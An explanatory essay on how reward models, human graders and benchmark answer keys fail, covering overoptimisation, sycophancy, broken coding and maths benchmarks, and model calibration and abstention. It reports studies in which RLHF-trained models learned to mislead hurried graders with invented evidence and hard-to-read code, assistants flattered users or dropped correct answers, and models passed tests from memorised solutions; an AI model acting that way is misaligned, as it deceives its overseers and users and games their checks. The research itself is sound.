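A reward model copies its graders' judgments imperfectly, and optimizing a language model for high scores will exploit the imperfections. The simplest method is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a mean of zero and the same spread. An answer with a score of 3 then has an expected quality of only 1.5, because on average half of its score is error. In this simple case, a higher score still means a better answer on average.

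In experiments at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders, because human labels would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the results. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even while the smaller model's score kept rising.

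They measured optimisation by how far the language model's answers had moved from where they started. Their measure, *d*, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes its own answers than the old model did. For picking the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and is back at its starting level at *d* = *a*/*b*. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2 and the whole gain is gone at *d* = 4. The KL divergence for this method is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers and the return to zero to choosing from about 24 million. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with a logarithm in place of the last *d*, and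 typically moved the model much further.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in this study it worked much like stopping training early and didn't raise the highest quality reached.

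Aouad and colleagues worked out how much more labels can help. Their upper limit on the gain in quality is

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1 and labels are the limiting factor, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.45σ and a million allow 5.39σ. A hundred times as many labels raises the limit by only 21%. Experiments tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. A curve of this shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

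In both sets of experiments, the model that stood in for the graders was right by definition. The results therefore measure how much quality a developer loses because a reward model copies its graders imperfectly, but not what happens when the graders share the same error.

### Graders who approve wrong answers

To measure errors that graders share, researchers need questions with known answers and graders who don't know those answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the grader had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program and the grader had ten minutes to test it. The 35 graders for the reading task were experienced readers, and the ten for the programming task were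 students who knew Python. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. Graders approved more of the answers after training, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The last two columns of the table cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
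|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these cases, the graders' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

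After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that graders couldn't follow, so they relied on a few tests of their own. In one example, its program passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

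Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled graders far less often, so the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The programming results also suggest that graders made the same mistakes. Two graders' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but a grader's verdict had a correlation of only 0.49 with the truth. If graders had erred independently, the correlation between their verdicts would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They probably erred together because they used the same shortcuts, such as trying a few small inputs. Hiring more graders of the same kind and taking a majority vote wouldn't have helped much, because voting removes only independent mistakes.

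The graders had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The programming result is also less surprising than it looks, because the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because it resembled what graders did, but it meant the model could neglect everything else without penalty. The models had 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder for a hurried grader to catch.

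### Do graders reward agreement?

Sycophancy is the best-studied case of a model exploiting graders' preferences. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants often abandoned correct answers when the user merely asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

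Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic used for training. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the graders' choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest influences, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Graders also favoured truthful answers.

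They also examined the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on these comparisons. They gave it 266 popular misconceptions, each with one reply that endorsed it and others that corrected it. The reward model preferred the endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably reflects style as much as agreement, since the bare corrections gave no reasons and each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts. In a fairer comparison, the corrections explained the mistake. The reward model usually preferred these, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time.

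A model should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid ones in three collections of human comparisons. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in two of the collections and about 52% in the third, Community Alignment. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

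The collections differed most when the user was wrong. On invalid moral claims, graders in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Graders in Community Alignment, who come from five countries, chose the more agreeable answer 2.3 points less often. The two groups judged different conversations under different instructions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the people or the task caused the difference. Either way, a developer's choice of graders can determine whether training rewards a model for endorsing a bad moral argument.

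Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that graders teach models to flatter. That is a reasonable reading of the data, but even a weak preference for flattery in the data can strongly affect a model, because optimisation favours whatever scores slightly higher. Measuring how much a model flatters before and after it learns from preferences is a better test.

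In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at different stages of training in three small open models, using three tests. On average, the models were as sycophantic after learning from example answers as they were at the end of training. Learning from preferences raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. On a test of advice about personal dilemmas, SmolLM3, the smallest of the three, scored 41.2% as a base model, 76.6% after learning from example answers and 74.2% after learning from preferences.

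This is strong evidence against blaming preferences alone, at least for these models, but it doesn't settle the question for large commercial ones. The three models have at most 8 billion parameters, and their developers used methods that adjust the model directly on comparisons, so there was no separate reward model to exploit. Sharma and colleagues had also found that Anthropic's Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy then increased.

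The result also does not rule out human labels as a cause. Liu points out that an example answer is itself a label, chosen from an almost unlimited range, and can be chosen as carelessly as any other. If people write agreeable examples, or if a developer copies them from an assistant that is already agreeable, the new model will learn to agree before anybody compares two answers. A developer who cleaned up only the comparisons would then miss the examples that caused the problem.

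Some sycophancy arises without new human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 already trained models a short profile of the user just before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points.

### What replaces the graders

Developers have good reasons to use fewer human graders and now have several substitutes for them. Each substitute removes many individual human judgements but still depends on someone getting at least one right.

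The most direct substitute for human labels is a model that compares or scores the answers. A person still decides what the model should look for, usually in a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much the rubric matters by picking 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour flattery. For each value, they trained one small Llama model with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

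Checking the automated judge also requires human labels. The judge that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used matched the majority view of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 examples, or 92%. The three had discussed the cases on which they first disagreed. The judge's 8% error rate is large compared with the 1.5-percentage-point gap it found in Community Alignment, although two other automated judges also found a small gap in the same direction. The error rate is less of a worry for the larger gaps in the other two collections.

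Where a program can check the answer, people supply only the answer key or the test suite. Wen and colleagues' models trained on true answers show how much a good key can help. But a check covers only what its author thought to include. Two of the models Yang and colleagues studied finished training with automatically checked rewards, and sycophancy rose during that stage in five of six comparisons. Four of the increases were small or moderate, but OLMo 3's sycophancy score on a test of political and philosophical opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. The experiment shows that checkable rewards don't remove a habit they never test, but not what in that stage caused the rise.

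A model can also write its own tasks. In programming, for example, it can invent a problem, run code to find the answer and train on the result. People then no longer label each problem, but they still choose which kinds of problem are worth solving and what the computer should accept as a solution. Generated tasks also don't always match their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a pipeline to generate 3,298 test messages, each meant to use a particular tactic, such as flattery or hostility. Two automated judges examined 210 of them without knowing the intended tactic. Both found it in 75.7% of the messages but agreed that it was the main tactic in only 23.3%, so relying on the generator's own labels would have led a researcher to misunderstand much of the test.

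The most ambitious substitute for human labels is weak-to-strong training, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) named. A stronger model learns from examples labelled by a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. It can do so because many of the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern. A capable model can learn addition from a supervisor that mislabels one sum in five at random, but if the supervisor always forgets to carry the one, the model may learn to do the same.

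*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on this method. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The result depends on these assumptions because a student can also disagree with its teacher by being wrong where the teacher was right. The paper also finds that the weak teacher and the training objective are the main sources of the remaining error, and that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

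Researchers can test whether a student model has surpassed its teacher only if they have better labels than the teacher's. In experiments they usually do, because they withhold a set of reliable labels until the end. Nobody would have such labels for a problem that no person can solve. Weak-to-strong training might still work on such a problem, but nobody could confirm it in the usual way.

These methods all require fewer human judgements, but developers rely more heavily on each one. One careless vote among 300,000 comparisons hardly matters, whereas a faulty rubric affects every answer that the automated judge grades, and a faulty test suite can reject correct programs thousands of times. Developers therefore depend less on human labels overall, but much of the remaining dependence is now on the people who write rubrics, tests and answer keys.

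### Errors in the answer keys

Recent audits have found that experts make many mistakes in such work. The clearest examples come from public benchmarks.

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. For each problem, the model gets a report of a fault in an open-source project and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests, which it doesn't see. The original version had so many faulty problems that in 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each. The 500 problems kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified, which developers used as a standard measure of progress for a year and a half.

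In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that wasn't in the problem description. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't include. One problem in a mathematics library described a single fault, but its tests also checked the repair of two others.

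The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where flaws are likely to be common. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. If the 362 problems outside that group are sound and nobody can pass the flawed ones honestly, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the best model may have been less than three points below a perfect programmer, rather than 19.

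The flaws can also put a worse model ahead of a better one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and in at least one case the model's reasoning showed that it remembered details of the real software's later release. OpenAI also found signs that models from Anthropic and Google had memorised problems. Suppose Model A solves 400 of the 418 sound problems and none of the flawed ones, for a score of 80.0%. If Model B solves only 380 sound problems but passes 31 flawed ones from memory, it ranks higher, with a score of 82.2%.

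OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of 731 public tasks that the data company Scale AI had released. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, had also adopted the test for its public dashboard because it offered "a clearer signal", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of that test too and withdrew its recommendation.

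OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the coding test it examined are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher reviewing their findings, judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the whole test. Five engineers separately examined each suspicious task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. The engineers' reasons overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. Careful reviewers therefore disagreed about which tasks were faulty and why, even with the code in front of them. The true number could be higher, because the engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

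The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with a third of its tasks being broken. The best model passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks broken in some other way. The model may have guessed an unstated requirement or known the original code, or the engineers may have been too harsh. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

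Lax tests are easy to miss because they record bad work as a pass. An auditor who starts with the problems that models fail, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, will mostly find tests that are too strict. The February audit was therefore likely to correct scores upwards, whatever OpenAI intended.

FrontierMath had similar trouble, even though mathematics ought to be easier to grade than software. It began as 350 very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research institute. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a new version on 12 June, after people had reviewed the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

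The institute corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to the website systems-analysis.ru. These 147 problems make up 42% of the test, but that isn't the share of wrong answers in the key, because some corrections changed the wording of a problem. Scores rose after the update but the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short digest of the institute's posts. This would be expected if most of the errors had made problems unsolvable for every model. The stable ranking also means that earlier comparisons between models were more trustworthy than earlier claims about how far any model was from solving the whole test.

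### Checking the audits

In two of these audits, AI systems found many of the errors and people confirmed them. This is a sensible use of models that now rival the experts who wrote the questions, but models flag answer keys that differ from their own answers. If a model and the key share a mistake, the model's answer counts as correct and nobody rechecks the question. Reviewers could find such cases by checking a random sample of the problems that models appear to solve.

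The auditors also had a stake in the outcome. OpenAI competes on the coding benchmarks it audited, and flawed tests are a welcome explanation when a company's scores stop improving. It did publish embarrassing findings: its own model had memorised solutions, its 2024 review had missed many flaws, and its February advice had lasted only until July. These admissions make the audits more believable, but they don't confirm the counts. Epoch AI was reviewing its own benchmark, which OpenAI supports. Artificial Analysis provided some outside evidence against SWE-bench Pro, but that evidence concerned copying from project histories, not badly written tests, so it doesn't confirm the 30% estimate.

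Independent engineers could check that estimate by reviewing a random sample of the 731 tasks, which are public. FrontierMath is harder to check because its problems are unpublished. Secrecy helps prevent models from memorising the problems from training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key. An outside group could review a sample in confidence and publish only the error rate.

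## Experiments: confidence, calibration and abstention

To study confident error, researchers also have to record how sure the model was, or whether it declined to answer, because an answer key alone doesn't show whether the user had any warning of a wrong answer. They can then check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it declines to answer the questions it would get wrong.

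### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is

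ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers and gets 42 of those right, or 70%. It states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 22 right, or 55%. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but it can still be wrong often. For example, a model that states 55% confidence in every answer and gets 55% right is perfectly calibrated and gets 45 of every 100 answers wrong.

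ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 64 answers right. If it had stated 64% every time, its ECE would have fallen from 0.14 to zero, but its confidence would not have helped the user decide which answers to check. The Brier score, another common measure, improves less with this change. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The original model scores 0.250, and the one that always states 64% scores 0.230. A model that correctly states 70% for the first group and 55% for the second scores 0.225.

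A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The original model scores 0.58, barely better than the 0.5 that random confidence values would give.

Averages can also hide miscalibration on rare cases. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of its answers about illnesses. Half of the answers concern common illnesses, and all of them are right. The other half concern rare illnesses, and 60% are right. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the model appears perfectly calibrated even though it is 20 points overconfident about rare illnesses. Researchers would have to calculate expected calibration error (ECE) separately for rare illnesses to detect this.

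### How well models predict their own mistakes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave the options probabilities that matched how often those options were right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

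"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes an experiment in which models answered open-ended questions and then estimated the probability that their answers were true. The models tended to overestimate this probability, but their estimates still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The estimates were better at this when the model could see several of its own attempts before judging one of them.

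Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model trained to do this on trivia could partly distinguish the arithmetic and programming problems it would solve from those it wouldn't. However, the probabilities it predicted on these new tasks were often far from its actual accuracy. This is a serious limitation for rare inputs, which are usually unfamiliar to the model.

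A model might make such predictions just by learning which questions are hard for everybody. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions contained some information about the particular model. The predicted chance of success also rose when the model received a relevant document or a useful hint.

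In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why these models were calibrated after pretraining even though nobody had trained them to be. They measured confidence by asking a model the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. If seven out of ten answers to a question about the capital of France mean "Paris", however phrased, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. By this measure, base models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

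Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation resembles the argument by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining removes miscalibration that a simple adjustment could fix. For pretraining to calibrate a model on the meaning of whole answers, the model must be able to estimate how likely it is to reach each answer before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues proved one step of their argument and supported the others with weaker theorems and experiments.

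The explanation led them to predict that calibration would fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model can't easily predict what answer its reasoning will reach. Their experiments confirmed this, even for base models. This is awkward for developers because much of current models' accuracy comes from step-by-step reasoning.

### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains the best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration. It reports that GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. The test used part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and counted the probability the model gave to every option, including those it didn't choose.

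Post-training made GPT-4's probabilities less trustworthy on one test, but it didn't make the model worse at answering questions. Its average accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions was about the same before and after, and it improved greatly on another test, TruthfulQA, which measures resistance to popular falsehoods.

The damage may be partly superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after a simple change of "temperature". This adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With *T* = 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%, which lowers the model's confidence but keeps the options in the same order. The adjustment doesn't help someone who reads only the model's words, which may be just as confident as before.

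Calibration can also vary between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were correct, so a doctor who relied on its confidence would often have been misled.

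It is hard to know whether the current leading models are better calibrated than GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The omission is odd because most benchmarks already provide a mark for each answer and some way to obtain a confidence, which is what the calculation needs.

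The newer evidence is mostly unfavourable. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning consistently broke the calibration of base models. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured calibration errors above 0.3 for every model it tested on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. It also found that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers worsened the overconfidence.

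Harder questions raise the expected calibration error (ECE) of any model that is always confident. A model that states 95% every time has an ECE of 0.05 on a test where it gets 90% right, and 0.45 on one where it gets 50% right. So an ECE of 0.3 on competition problems doesn't mean that these models are four times as badly calibrated as GPT-4. The increase during reinforcement learning is better evidence against the training method, because it comes from comparing a model with itself on the same kind of problem.

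Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an earlier finding from their group that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A developer who uses a model to check its own answers might therefore get a more sceptical judgement by presenting the answers as someone else's.

### From declining to answering wrongly

Answering a question instead of declining it also signals confidence. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. The models, released between 2020 and 2023, had to add numbers, solve anagrams, answer questions about geography and science, and transform text. Zhou and colleagues classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

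Larger models and those with more post-training gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and often answered incorrectly instead. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Some of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in pairs with the same pretraining, but only one model in each pair had post-training. The post-trained models avoided questions much less often and gave many more incorrect answers, so size alone can't explain these changes.

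A model can become more accurate and also more dangerous if it gives more wrong answers instead of abstaining. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an old model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer 50. Its successor gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and declines to answer five. Accuracy has doubled, but users now receive 15 more wrong answers. The old model gave a wrong answer to 29% of the questions it didn't get right, and the new model to 88%.

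Ideally, a model would avoid answering more often as questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues found that models made more errors on harder questions but mostly didn't avoid them more often. They also found no level of difficulty low enough for users to safely trust the answers. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92", and a user who had seen it add the longer numbers correctly would have no reason to check.

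Avoidance fell partly because of how it was defined. "Avoidant" responses included text that didn't address the question, which base models often produced. When a model gives a wrong answer instead of irrelevant text, it becomes more misleading without losing any ability to indicate that it doesn't know. The post-trained models' responses did more often state that they lacked the knowledge to answer, but this increase was too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

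Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning. They later posted dozens of examples of the same faults in three 2024 models, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These examples show that the faults persisted in newer models, but they don't show how common the faults were, because the researchers selected which examples to post.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis measures nearly the same thing for current models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones. The company also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough. In one question, the model must give the energy content of a type of coal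 coke in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 is wrong, and an admission of uncertainty counts as declining to answer.

Models have no access to search or other tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Two figures summarise the results:

Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

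In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 on deliberately difficult questions. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model must have answered 37% wrongly. It gave partly right answers to the remaining 6% or declined to answer them. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get fully right, was 86% (37/43). Of its clearly right or wrong answers, 39% (37/94) were wrong.

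The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' proposal, but the instructions don't state this threshold. A model that interprets "confident" as 90% sure will decline many questions on which a guess would have raised its score, so the results depend partly on how a model interprets that word.

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

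In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score at the start of November, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

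The table breaks down the results of six models. Artificial Analysis published some of the figures, and the rest are calculated from those. Because of rounding, the figures are approximate and a row may not add up to exactly 100%.

| Model and setting | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1, Nov. 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
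| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1, Nov. 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1, Nov. 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1, Apr. 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1, Nov. 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1, Nov. 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Models reach the lowest hallucination rates by declining more questions rather than by knowing more answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates at the launch even though it got only 16% of the questions right. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model in November 2026, but when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy isn't listed among the leaders, but its other results set an upper limit on it. Argon wasn't in the top three for net score, so it scored no more than about 46. Given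 its hallucination rate of 4%, it got at most about 48% of the questions right and declined or only partly answered at least roughly half.

Carbon declined many questions, but they were almost certainly the ones it was more likely to get wrong, which is what a user would want. About 93% of its clearly right or wrong answers were right, compared with 76% of Fable's. If Carbon had declined questions at random, it would have been able to answer about 93% of all the questions correctly, which is very unlikely because the most accurate model got 68%.

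Fable gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Questions with no right answer

A model that always guesses will sometimes be right on an ordinary test, but never on questions that have no answer. AbstentionBench, the test with which Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning reduced abstention, covers many kinds of unanswerable question. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) focuses on things that don't exist.

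Researchers built more than 60,000 invented terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, for example turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of text with over 2.3 trillion tokens, then asked 21 models about samples of the rest. They counted any answer as a hallucination unless the model declined to answer.

The models accepted invented terms far more often when asked what the terms meant than when asked whether they existed. The rate rose from 2.8% to 35.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.1% to 54.8% for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting. These models could often recognise that a term was invented, but still accepted it in many cases when the question assumed it was real. A patient who has misheard a diagnosis will ask this kind of question, because they already believe the term is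 real.

Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters explained 50.9% of the invented terms, compared with 26.4% for the version with 8 billion. Specialised training had mixed results. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, hallucinated on 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. However, a legal version of Mistral hallucinated on 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

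Jung and Gonen also asked the models about real concepts. The models that declined most often on invented concepts tended to decline more on well-known ones too, so part of their success came from a general tendency to decline. Across models and question types, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare real concepts, but only at 0.322 with abstention on common ones. A model that guesses about invented terms will therefore probably guess about rare ones, and researchers can use invented terms to study such guessing with little effort.

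The scoring can be too strict or too lenient. A reader could reasonably work out what some of the invented terms would mean, such as "levamisole dermatitis", which combines the name of a drug with a word for skin inflammation. A model got credit for abstaining if it offered such a reading as a guess, but not if it stated the reading flatly. Jung and Gonen also inspected 64 responses that counted as abstaining and found false statements in 11, usually about a related subject that the model had offered instead.

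The newest commercial models in the study were from the Gemini 2.5 family, released in 2025. The lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have fallen sharply since then, which suggests that some current models would do better, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test questions with a false premise.

### Training for calibrated answers

If training that rewards only correct answers encourages overconfidence, a developer could also reward accurate statements of confidence. Damani and colleagues proposed training of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). A simple version gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence, *c*, and the outcome. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

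p − [p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²]

The average reward is highest when *c* equals *p*. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 100% confidence earns an average of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, while one that states 70% earns 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49. Without the penalty, the model would earn an average of 0.70 whatever confidence it stated, so the reward would not encourage it to report uncertainty accurately.

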